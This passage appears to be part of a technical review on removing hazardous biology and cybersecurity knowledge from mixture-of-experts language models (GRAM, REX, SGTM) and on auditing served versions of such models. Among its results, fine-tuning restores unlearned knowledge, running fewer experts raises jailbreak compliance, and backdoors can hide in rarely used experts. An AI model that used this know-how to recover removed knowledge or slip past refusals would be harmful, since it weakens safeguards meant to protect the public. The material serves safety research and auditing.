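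The most demanding check is further fine-tuning, and dense models often fail it too. Xu and colleagues trained the dense model Yi-6B to unlearn a set of texts (the forget set), then briefly fine-tuned it on the same texts. With one version of gradient ascent, unlearning lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, and fine-tuning raised it back to about 77%. Related and even unrelated text also restored the knowledge, but more slowly than the forget set did. When unlearning had severely damaged a model's general performance, prompting could not recover the knowledge, but fine-tuning often could.

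Xu and colleagues therefore classify unlearning by whether the knowledge comes back and whether other abilities survive. If neither the knowledge nor the general ability returns, the developer has broken the model. The goal is permanent forgetting without other damage, and the researchers found only one case that seemed to achieve it.

In both sparse and dense models, then, these methods tend to suppress knowledge instead of deleting it. In a sparse model, a method can also suppress knowledge by leaving an expert unused, and the experts that do run are unevenly protected. Preventing the routing shift removes the problem specific to sparse models but doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is deleted. Jin and colleagues compared nine general unlearning methods on sparse models before and after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning (covered in the next section), but did not include SEUF,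 GRIP or TRACE.

None of the papers that introduced those three methods reports a fine-tuning test either. A developer who uses one of the methods should fine-tune the unlearned model on ordinary data that excludes the hazardous subject, give the original model the same training for comparison, and measure WMDP and MMLU scores at several points during training.

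## Moving hazardous knowledge into experts that can be deleted

Every unlearning method in the previous section changes parameters that stay in the released model, so further training can undo the changes. A developer could instead train the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in parts chosen in advance, and then delete those parts. On their own, sparse models spread a subject over many experts, so researchers have tried to force the separation, at first during a model's initial training and more recently in sparse models that were already trained.

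### Controlling which parameters learn from which text

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, replaced the learned router with a label that sent every token of a document to the expert for its source. Each layer had eight experts, one for each source, such as medical papers or court opinions. To remove a subject, they switched off its expert and measured the change in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where higher is worse. In their smallest model, perplexity on medical papers rose from 12.4 to 18.6, compared with 21.9 for a model that had never seen such papers. Switching off the expert therefore raised perplexity by about two thirds of the gap between the two models. Gururangan and colleagues warn that this cannot guarantee forgetting, because attention and the embeddings are trained on every document.

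*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls only where the network learns. The whole network helps to predict each token, but when the training algorithm passes back the error on text labelled as being about a subject, a mask blocks it everywhere except in a chosen region. That region then develops features for the subject. It also helps to predict related text that nobody labelled, which leaves the rest of the network less error from which to learn the subject. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, with only some of the stories about forests labelled, gradient routing removed the topic better than leaving out the labelled stories did, but it also reduced general performance more.

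In their larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they directed what the model learned from 20 virology-related words into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.7 on virology text and 1.9 on ordinary web text, so deletion alone was not selective. After 32 steps of repair on web text and brief retraining on two virology documents, the loss was above its original level by 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on web text.

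Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, applied the idea to every layer in a method called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserve some neurons and attention heads for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as covering that subject runs through the whole network but updates only the reserved part. Text labelled as ordinary runs with the reserved part switched off and updates the rest. Unlabelled text runs through and updates the whole network.

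In one experiment, a dense model with 254 million parameters was trained on Wikipedia, with 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer and one of 32 attention heads reserved for biology. General performance fell about as much as it would from a 5% cut in compute. After the reserved part was deleted, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology to bring its loss on that subject back to the level of a model trained on unfiltered data. A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science needed the same amount. After unlearning with RMU, which disrupts a layer's hidden state, 13 million tokens were enough.

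### GRAM: adding modules before training

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built on all three methods. Their GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), from July 2026, gives each layer one large feed-forward block, the core, and a small module for each restricted field. With $m_i$ equal to 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off, the output is

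$$y = E_{\text{core}}(x)+\sum_i m_i\,E_i(x)$$

The text's label sets the $m_i$ during training, and the operator sets them afterwards. GRAM has no learned router and does not choose experts token by token, so it is a dense model with removable parts rather than a mixture of experts in the usual sense. The terminology can be confusing because an ICML abstract of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* calls the method "gradient-routed mixture-of-experts".

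A batch of virology text runs through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but updates the core and the other shared parameters only with a probability the developer chooses. A batch of general text runs through the core and updates it. A random module is also active with a second probability the developer chooses, so that the core learns to work with modules on or off.

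Roland and colleagues score a model by its compute ratio. If a model's loss on some kind of text equals the loss that an ordinary model reached after 60% of its training, its ratio is 0.6. Ideally, the ratio is close to 1 on general text and on fields left on, and low on fields switched off. The table shows ratios for small models trained on children's stories, with four story topics as the restricted fields. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 128 text sequences from each removed topic.

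| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning after training) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Even the filtered models score 0.78 on topics they never saw, because much of what a model learns from one children's story applies to others. GRAM's scores are close to theirs in every column. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on the unwanted text, loses nearly all of its effect after fine-tuning. DEMix does badly throughout because it has no shared core, so each expert must learn basic English from its own texts.

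Letting restricted text update the core more often improves performance on general text but makes removal less effective. In the same stories, raising the probability of an update from zero to one increased the ratio on general text from 0.90 to 0.97 and the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. The more realistic experiments used a probability of one half, so some virology text still updated the core.

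### How GRAM scales and what it saves

For those experiments, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each from virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. GRAM roughly matched models trained separately on filtered data on general text, the fields left on and the fields switched off.

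Roland and colleagues then repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training data for larger models. GRAM's results were close to those of the filtered models at every size. The gap between kept and removed fields, measured in compute ratios, widened as the models grew. They suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which carries over to a removed field, while large models learn more that is specific to that field.

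Roland and colleagues did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on the field it kept was far from the trend, which they attribute to its settings. They also note in their summary that larger models are still better at the removed fields in absolute terms, even though the compute ratio falls.

The fine-tuning test trained each reduced model on about half a million tokens from each removed field. GRAM resisted this training about as well as filtering did, and larger models resisted it better. But the number of tokens was the same at every model size. It equaled 22% of the smallest model's original training text for a field and 0.2% of the largest model's, so the larger models' greater resistance is partly due to a relatively weaker attack.

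The fivefold saving applies to a developer who wants five versions of a model, one with none of the four fields and four with one field each. Filtering would take five training runs, while GRAM takes one. Because GRAM's modules can be switched on in any combination, the same run provides sixteen versions. A developer who wants only one reduced version for open release saves nothing, because one filtered run would produce it. If the developer also wants a full version for trusted users, GRAM takes one run instead of two.

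Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, in which they trained a model on general text only and then trained a separate LoRA adapter on each restricted field. In most tests this did about as well as GRAM at the same compute, but the adapters interfered with one another when several were on together, whereas GRAM's modules did not. GRAM also did better when half of the training text had no label, with a compute ratio of 0.60 on removed fields compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. The unlabelled half was random, and real labelling errors are probably harder to handle because a classifier tends to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly.

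Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and is not sure it ever will, according to its article *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Nobody has yet shown how to instruction-tune a GRAM model without mixing the fields again. The published work also does not include a version for sparse models with learned routers.

### REX: relocating knowledge in a finished sparse model

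GRAM and SGTM have to start before the model has learned anything. Jin and colleagues wanted a method for sparse models that already exist. Their method, REX, has six steps:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router picks more often on hazardous text than on ordinary text, by the widest margin. Copy them, along with their rows in the router.
2. Multiply the eight originals by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7, so that they compete less with the copies but keep most of their general use.
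3. Train the routers and routed experts on both kinds of text, with the masks and losses below. Leave everything else frozen, including attention and shared experts.
4. Delete the added experts and their router rows (the excision), but store them.
5. Clean up what remains by applying RMU to the experts in a few early layers.
6. Put the added experts back, fine-tune the whole model for its normal uses, and delete them again before release.

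One mask in step 3 lets hazardous text update only the added experts and the routers, and ordinary text update only the original experts and the routers. On ordinary text, a second mask sets the added experts' scores to minus infinity before the layer picks its top eight, so only the original experts process that text. The original experts also get no more training on hazardous text, so their knowledge of it should fade.

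The masks apply only during this training, so the router also has to learn where to send each text once they are gone. One loss controls how much weight the added experts get. Let $\bar z$ be their share of the gate weights, averaged over the tokens and layers of a batch. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Jin and colleagues set a floor of 75% for this share on hazardous text and a ceiling of 2% on ordinary text. The penalty, which they call the mass loss, is six times any shortfall below the floor, or simply the excess above the ceiling:

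$$6\,\max(0,\ 0.75-\bar z)\ \text{ (hazardous)},\qquad \max(0,\ \bar z-0.02)\ \text{ (ordinary)}$$

An added expert could meet the ceiling and still run on ordinary text with a tiny weight, taking the place of an original one. The rank loss is meant to prevent this. With $s_K$ for the lowest score that gets an original expert picked and $h_{\max}$ for the highest score of any added expert, it is the average over ordinary tokens of

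$$\max\big(0,\ \delta-(s_K-h_{\max})\big)$$

where the margin $\delta$ was 0.1.

In the toy layer from the first section, experts 1 to 4 score 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, and two of them run. If REX adds a copy of expert 3, the copy also scores 1.0 at first. On ordinary text, $s_K$ and $h_{\max}$ are then both 1.0 and the rank loss is 0.1, which pushes the copy's score down to 0.9 or less. On hazardous text, if the copy runs beside expert 1, its gate weight is 0.27 and the mass loss is 6 × (0.75 − 0.27) ≈ 2.9. The copy would have to score about 3.1 to reach a gate weight of 0.75 while expert 1 stays at 2.0.

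"Relocation" can overstate how much knowledge moves. In four of the six tests, including both on Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues also kept the added experts frozen during step 3, so those copies held only what the originals already had. Training made the routers more likely to send hazardous text to the copies and adjusted the originals to work without it.

The method raised the added experts' share of the gate weights on biosecurity text from at most 27% to between 65% and 76%. On cybersecurity text, for which the training set was far smaller, the share reached only 35–47%. On ordinary text, the share sometimes exceeded the ceiling, and in one model it was still 20%.

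Step 3 takes little compute. For biosecurity on Qwen3.5, it used 273 million tokens and about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the estimated compute for the original training.

### What the deletion removes

Jin and colleagues tested REX on three models: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B; Intern-S2, a model for scientific work with the same number of experts; and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which has 128 experts per layer. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions before any fine-tuning.

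| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Added experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Cleanup only, nothing added or deleted | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Deletion and cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Same, with the added experts put back | 80.8 | 61.9 | 71.0 |

The main result is the difference between the last two rows. On Qwen3.5, deleting the added experts lowers the score from 80.8% to 32.4%, while MMLU falls from 80.1% to 77.2%. The original model scored 82.4% on MMLU, so the whole procedure lowers it by 5.2 points. Jin and colleagues conclude that the hazardous knowledge is stored in the added experts.

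The second row casts doubt on part of that claim. Before the cleanup, deleting the same experts still left a score of 63% to 70%, so most of the knowledge was elsewhere in the model. The cleanup lowered the score by another 31 to 37 points, but it used RMU, which mostly keeps a model from retrieving what it knows, as the previous section described.

Restoring the added experts raises Qwen3.5's score by 48 points, but much of that gain may come from routing text around experts that the cleanup altered in layers 7 to 9. With the added experts in place, biosecurity text largely bypasses the altered ones, and later layers may again receive the input they need to retrieve their own facts. If so, only about 19 of the 48 points depend on knowledge in the added experts, because deleting them before the cleanup lowered the score by that much. Restoring the added experts in layers 7 to 9 only would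 test this explanation. If the score rose to about 63%, the rest of the model must have kept the knowledge after the cleanup.

The control with random experts supports a modest version of the claim. On Intern-S2 before the cleanup, the score averaged 78.9% over five trials when eight random original experts per layer were deleted, compared with 79.4% when nothing was. Deleting the added experts lowered it to 64.3%, and MMLU was about 82% either way. As in the removal tests described earlier, though, the researchers did not match the random experts to the added ones by how heavily the model uses them on the subject, and they ran the control on only one model.

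They also tested the parts of step 3 separately on Intern-S2. With the gradient mask alone, which is essentially SGTM's rule applied to a finished model, deletion lowered the score to 68.4%. With the second mask added, the score after deletion was slightly higher, at 70.2%. Adding the two routing losses as well brought it down to 64.3%. Most of the reduction therefore came from copying and scaling the experts and from the gradient mask.

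### What survives fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine general unlearning methods. Before fine-tuning, REX was about as good as the best of the nine. It had the lowest WMDP score in three of six tests and was never more than five points above the lowest. Gradient ascent destroyed general ability in every test, and several other methods did so in some tests. The best of the nine varied between RMU, gradient difference and PDU, which flattens the model's predictions on hazardous text while limiting the loss on ordinary text.

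They then fine-tuned every version on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which they had removed the life-science material. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP after this fine-tuning. The third row shows the best result in each column from the nine methods, excluding those that had ruined the model.

| Version that went into fine-tuning | Qwen3.5, biology | Intern-S2, biology | Gemma 4, biology | Qwen3.5, cyber | Intern-S2, cyber | Gemma 4, cyber |
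|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.0 | 84.5 | 78.8 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 51.1 |
| RMU | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 | 40.6 | 51.2 | 35.7 |
| Best of the nine methods | 76.0 | 75.6 | 60.8 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 35.5 |
| REX, reduced model | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 | 35.9 | 35.9 | 35.7 |
| REX, full model, reduced afterwards | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 | 27.3 | 29.8 | 34.0 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the figures in the bottom row. These apply to a developer who follows step 6, fine-tuning the model with the added experts in place and deleting them just before release. They are the right figures for judging the model on the day it comes out.

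Someone who downloads the model does not have the added experts, so cannot put them back. The row above is closer to that situation. In that row, the biology scores return to between 56% and 65%, and on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 they end within half a point of the scores for deletion without cleanup. Ordinary fine-tuning on data without the life sciences appears to have undone the cleanup but not the deletion. However, a downloader would start from the version in the bottom row, and Jin and colleagues report no second round of fine-tuning on it.

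This row is also the fairer comparison with the nine methods, since the models they produced were all fine-tuned in their reduced form. REX still does better on biology, by 5 to 13 points. On cybersecurity it does better by 4 to 5 points in two models and has no advantage on Gemma 4. So deletion removes some knowledge that fine-tuning does not easily restore. On biology, this loss is roughly a third to two fifths of the original model's margin over guessing.

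Jin and colleagues attribute the benefit of step 6 to routing. Text related to the hazardous subject goes to the added experts, so deleting them also removes whatever the model learned from that text. But the fine-tuning data contained little life science, so there can't have been much of this text to route. Another possibility is that the model performs well enough with the added experts in place that training does little to repair the damage from the cleanup. The two explanations predict different results on data rich in biology, where step 6 would be much more useful to a developer if the first explanation is correct.

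### Losses in nearby subjects

MMLU averages hide most of the side effects. Accuracy on the ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the questions, fell from 86.9% to 66.9% for the reduced Qwen3.5, from 88.7% to 68.2% for Intern-S2 and from 81.5% to 59.8% for Gemma 4. The fine-tuning in step 6 raised these scores to between 67% and 77%. All other subjects together lost only one to three points. Removing cybersecurity had a similar effect on the four computer science subjects, where Qwen3.5 fell from 81.8% to 58.5%.

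Jin and colleagues treat these losses as part of removing the target domain, but a hospital or a biology teacher would still need the ordinary biology that is lost. Cleanup without deletion left Intern-S2 at 85.8% on the biology and health subjects, so the deletion step that REX adds removes ordinary biology along with the hazardous part. Other methods face the same difficulty. Cloud and colleagues point out that making a biological weapon requires much the same knowledge as biology in general, and no choice of masks will separate facts that serve both purposes.

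The labels also limit precision. REX used text collections made for WMDP, which was also the test used to measure its success. A developer concerned about a different hazard would first have to assemble such a collection. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

### Attacks that nobody has tried

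None of these results come from a determined attacker. The fine-tuning data for REX excluded the subject an attacker would want to restore, and GRAM's test used only half a million tokens. Shilov and colleagues trained longer on the removed subject, and their model recovered all of it, as the filtered models did. Training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on their 92 million tokens of biology, mixed with as much ordinary text, would take about three chip-hours, so compute would not be the obstacle. It is unknown whether that much training would be enough for a model of this size, and text on pathogens is harder to collect than Wikipedia articles.

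An attacker might not need to train the model at all. Earlier work found that filtered models can still use hazardous information in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM. A reader of a forum post by Roland and colleagues asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models can work out missing knowledge for themselves. The reply was that the developer of a closed model could monitor prompts for hazardous information, and that supplying it would at least take the attacker some effort. Only the second point applies to open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor prompts when others run the model.

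The measures are also proxies. Neither a multiple-choice test like WMDP nor GRAM's compute ratio, which reflects only next-token prediction, shows whether a reduced model could still help someone plan an experiment. Jin and colleagues also do not report the checks for false unlearning from the previous section, such as adding worked examples to the prompt or rewriting the questions. Those checks would be worth running first because much of REX's low score depends on RMU.

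### Different capabilities for different users

These methods were designed for hosted models as well as open release. With GRAM or REX, a company could serve one model to everyone and turn on the virology part only for a laboratory it has vetted. Trusted users would lose little, since the full REX version of Qwen3.5 scored 81.7% on WMDP-Bio after fine-tuning, compared with 84.0% for the original model after the same training. The company would not need a second copy of the model without the added experts, because blocking them in the router gave the same scores as deleting them, to within half a point, in two tests on cybersecurity. Blocking would not protect a model with open weights, because anyone could lift the block.

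Keeping a full version creates a risk of theft. With REX, the public and full models share every parameter except the added experts and their router rows, so a thief who has the public model needs only those. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, that means 320 experts, or about a billion parameters if they are the same size as those of Qwen3.6, which take up 2 GB at 16 bits per parameter. A developer who releases the reduced version should guard this small file as carefully as the full model, or destroy it if no trusted user needs it. A filtered model has no removed experts to steal.

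## Auditing the version of a sparse model that is served

Users may get a different version of a sparse model from the one evaluators tested, even when the weight files are identical. In vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, one line of configuration makes a model run fewer experts per token. Operators may want to do this for speed. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeStart* that running about two thirds of the usual experts made text generation 15% to 28% faster with eight simultaneous requests.

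An auditor therefore has to show that the tested version is the one in use and that the tests reached all of it:

1. Record the weights and settings of the tested version, as listed below.
2. Run the tests on the serving system, or on a copy with the same settings, and count the tokens that each expert processes.
3. Add test texts until even the least-used experts have run many times. If some never run, have the operator block them and test again.
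4. Compare the public service's answers with the tested version's, on requests that the operator cannot tell apart from ordinary ones.
5. Repeat the relevant tests whenever an entry in the record changes.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | A cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of every file, including adapters |
| Numerical precision | The number format of the experts, the routers and attention |
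| Experts per token | How many run, any rule that varies this, and whether the gate weights still add up to 1 |
| Capacity | Any limit on tokens per expert, and what happens to the overflow |
| Changed experts | Every pruned, merged or blocked expert, with the method and the texts used to choose it |
| Software and hardware | Program versions, attention code, caching, GPU type and how the model is split across GPUs |
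| Prompt handling | Chat format, system prompt and filters |

A hash shows which files the operator holds, but not which files the service loads. The software row matters because *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that switching the attention code or turning on caching changed much of the text models wrote.

### How other users' requests can change an answer

Serving programs process many requests together in a batch. In a dense model, the computation for one request uses nothing from the others, as *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) explains. A sparse model can lose this separation if each expert has a capacity, which is a limit on the number of tokens it processes at once. For a batch of $T$ tokens and $E$ experts, $k$ of which run per token, the usual limit is

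$$C=\gamma\,\frac{Tk}{E}$$

where the operator chooses $\gamma$. With 512 tokens and 8 of 256 experts per token, each expert receives 16 tokens on average, and a $\gamma$ of 1.25 gives it room for 20. If other users' requests have already filled those 20 places, the next token loses that expert's contribution. In the toy layer from the first section, experts 1 and 3 together produced (1.46, 0.46). If expert 3 is full and the layer skips it, the output becomes (1.46, 0.73). If expert 3 supported a refusal, whether the model refuses could then depend on who else is using the service.

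A related design, expert-choice routing, lets each expert take its highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch, so different users' tokens compete directly.

Many current systems have no capacity limit. DeepSeek states in its technical report that V3 drops no tokens in training or in use, and vLLM normally runs every expert that the router picks. But capacity depends on the serving software as well as the model, so an operator can add a limit later. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes a limit to reduce the delay that overloaded experts cause. Potraghloo and colleagues list four recent methods that redirect tokens to experts the batch is already using, or cap the number of different experts per batch. These methods make one user's output depend on other users' requests even without a capacity limit.

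A weaker batch effect occurs in every model. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order often depends on the batch size. In a sparse model, this tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied experts is chosen. *Inference for Reasoning Models* found that outputs varied more with the batch in the sparse models it tested, but it did not log the routing, so the cause is uncertain.

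Potraghloo and colleagues measured how request order affects a safety test by running the unmodified DeepSeek-V2-Lite twice on the same 472 harmful requests, in a different order each time. Seventeen answers changed from safe to harmful and 19 from harmful to safe, so about 8% of the labels changed, but the overall share of harmful answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Across 84 such comparisons on seven models, that share never changed by more than 2.75 points. An auditor should therefore expect the share to be similar between runs, but not every answer to be the same, and should rerun the original model before treating a difference of two or three points as meaningful.

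Exact repetition is possible but slows serving. Thinking Machines Lab published code in 2025 that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), it gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a dense Qwen model but cut throughput by about 61.5%. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a loss of up to 52% for a similar mode in SGLang, another serving program. Two approaches with smaller slowdowns are to enforce repeatability only for the requests that need it, as *LLM-42* (2026) proposes, or to fix the batch size for a whole deployment, as in *BlockLock* (2026).

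*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that fixing the order of addition for every batch size does not keep outputs the same when the model is split across GPUs differently. It also would not help with capacity limits, because the order of addition does not change whether an expert is full.

### How much text it takes to reach every expert

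Tests of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B would have to reach all 10,240 of its routed experts. If an expert receives a share $p$ of tokens, and each token is an independent draw, the chance that it runs at least once in $n$ tokens is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance,

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3.0}{p}$$

An expert that receives one token in 100,000 needs about 300,000 test tokens for a 95% chance of being used at least once. A safety test of 100 short requests and refusals might total 20,000 tokens, which gives an 18% chance. These figures are for a single expert. If a model had 100 experts this rare, a test of 300,000 tokens would miss about five of them on average.

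It is optimistic to assume that each token uses an expert independently, because neighbouring tokens tend to share a subject. *MoE-Beyond* (2025) found that 122 prompts together used the experts in one layer fairly evenly, while a single prompt relied on a small group. Suppose an expert runs on 20 tokens in one out of every 2,000 texts, each 1,000 tokens long. Its average share is still one in 100,000, but an auditor now needs about 6,000 texts, or 6 million tokens, for a 95% chance of using it.

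The measured use of each expert depends heavily on the text. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* ran a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia and as many of code. At most one expert per layer went unused on each kind of text. But the 64 busiest experts for the two kinds overlapped by only 16%, less than the 25% expected by chance. *PRIME* (2026) classed 24.5% of the experts in the older Qwen3-30B-A3B as having near-zero use on its own sample. A test set should therefore mix many subjects, languages and formats, and the auditor should report the token count for each expert instead of the total.

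Running an expert once also tests little of its behaviour. Its gate weight may have been small, and it ran with only one of trillions of possible combinations of other experts. Much of the expert may also have stayed inactive. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026) found that 284 neurons in one expert of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, over half of the total, never activated on 2,048 samples of Wikipedia text. This result overstates the problem because the experiment deliberately set 95% of activations to zero. Researchers have hidden unwanted behaviour in experts that a model rarely uses, in work such as *BadMoE* (2025).

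An auditor can search a large text collection for passages that use the rarest experts and build test questions from those passages. Blocking the experts that no test reaches is simpler, but it creates a new version of the model that needs its own tests. Even rarely used experts can be essential for some problems, according to *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026).

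### What blocking and pruning do to knowledge

In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) blocked experts in two small models. For each kind of fact, they found the 100 neurons that contributed most to the right answer and ranked experts by how many of those neurons each expert held. The table shows the effect of blocking the top ten experts, about 1% or less of each model's routed experts. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, where the reciprocal rank is 1 if the right word comes first among the model's predictions, 0.5 if it comes second, and so on.

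| Kind of fact | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 |
| Languages of countries | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.68 |
| People's birthplaces | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.60 |
| Colours inside fruit | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.41 |

The paper's abstract reports a "76% drop" for OLMoE, but its score on capitals fell to 0.76, a drop of 24%. Li and colleagues credit Qwen's resilience to its greater depth and its shared expert, but the two models also differ in training, and the results include no comparison with blocking random experts. The unevenness of the effect matters more to an auditor, because a test of light pruning, or of one subject, is weak evidence about heavier pruning or another subject. Blocking five experts lowered Qwen's score on capitals only to 0.68, but blocking five more lowered it to 0.40.

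Pruning permanently deletes experts to save memory. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) score each expert by multiplying its gate weight by the magnitude of its output vector, averaged over the tokens on which it runs, and delete the experts with the lowest scores. With half its experts deleted this way, Kimi K2 scored 62.4% on coding, compared with 63.1% before, but its average on multiple-choice tests fell from 78.0% to 64.3%. Deleting the least-used experts instead reduced the coding score to 5.6%. The sample texts used for ranking matter as much as the ranking method, and some models pruned using general web text instead of code could no longer write working programs.

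Merging averages several experts into one, so the router can no longer choose between them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, merging half of the experts with one common method lowered the coding score from 55.8% to 36.4%, while pruning lowered it only to 54.1%. On multiple-choice tests, the merged model did slightly better than the pruned one. WMDP is also a multiple-choice test, so a pruned copy's WMDP score might fall further than its practical ability to help with a weapon.

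Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, pruned four models for biomedical work. Qwen3.6, which has 256 experts per layer, kept nearly all its biomedical ability after losing half of them, and with one method its score on medical multiple-choice questions rose by about 7%. Its general ability fell by about 31%.

Pruning can introduce factual errors before ordinary scores fall. Increasing the pruning of gpt-oss-20b from 37.5% to 50% raised the share of literature summaries with invented content from 10.5% to 17.3%, although the model kept 97% of its overall score on biomedical writing tasks. Another model, with only a quarter of its experts removed, wrote mg/ml where the source had ng/ml, a millionfold error. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) likewise warns that a single average score can hide severe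 losses in less common subjects.

### What running fewer experts does to refusals

Studies of pruning have tested refusals much less. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty, 2026) reports nearly flat safety scores after pruning, but its safety tests cover gender bias, truthfulness and moral judgement, not refusals. When half of gpt-oss-20b's experts were deleted at random and the model was briefly retrained, its safety score went from 58.2 to 57.8, while its score on science and medicine fell from 56.8 to 44.8. A safety score that barely changes after such damage can't establish that a pruned model is safe. *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* found larger shifts in two sparse models, and merging was the least stable method.

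The best evidence on refusals comes from experiments that run fewer experts per token without removing any from the model. Potraghloo and colleagues used a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse. The table shows the percentage of 472 harmful requests that each model answered. In the last column, the model ran its usual number of experts per token for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then fewer.

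| Model | Usual experts | About two thirds | Two thirds after a full start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 46.6 | 65.0 | 46.0 |
| OLMoE | 24.2 | 33.7 | 25.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.6 | 50.2 | 44.2 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 41.7 | 42.5 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.6 | 6.0 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.0 | 5.8 | – |
| Moonlight-16B | 86.9 | 81.6 | – |

The increases in the first three rows are statistically significant. MMLU scores fell by less than two points in each case, so an accuracy test would have missed the increases. Human reviewers who counted only clearly harmful answers put the rise for Qwen1.5-MoE at 13.6 points instead of 18.4. On plain requests without a jailbreak, that model's total did not change. Qwen3 and Moonlight refused more often with fewer experts.

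Part of the pattern comes from the gate weights. The weights of the selected experts always add up to 1 in some models, as in the first section's formula, but not in others, where removing an expert also shrinks the routed experts' total contribution. All five models without this fixed total became less safe at some reduced number of experts. Of the four with it, only Qwen3 became less safe, and only with two experts running instead of eight, when its accuracy had collapsed too.

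Running all the experts at the start works because most of the change arises while the model processes the prompt and begins its answer. The method kept at least 85% of the speed gain for batches of 8 and 32 requests. It failed against some jailbreaks that specify the answer's opening words, and nobody has tested it on models above 57 billion parameters.

### When a changed copy needs fresh tests

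The effects of lower numerical precision also need checking, in both sparse and dense models. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen found that lowering precision switched up to 21% of answers between biased and unbiased while the total score stayed the same. The effect on refusals is hard to predict from accuracy. A four-bit copy of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, but the share of jailbreak requests it answered was 8.5 percentage points lower.

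| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Batch size or GPU layout | A sample of each test, to confirm that differences stay within normal variation |
| Capacity limit or sharing of experts within a batch | Refusals and ability, under realistic traffic |
| Fewer experts per token | Refusals with several jailbreaks, and ability |
| Lower precision | Refusals and ability, comparing answers one by one |
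| Pruned, merged or blocked experts | All tests, including coverage and factual errors in the intended field |
| Retraining after pruning | All tests, including those for harmful fine-tuning |

When auditing a pruned copy of an unlearned model, the auditor should also repeat the checks for false unlearning, because deleting an expert makes the router send tokens to another expert, which unlearning may have left intact. Refusal tests take too little compute to justify skipping them. Potraghloo and colleagues report that running and grading 1,416 requests took minutes on one workstation GPU.

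### Checking the served model from outside

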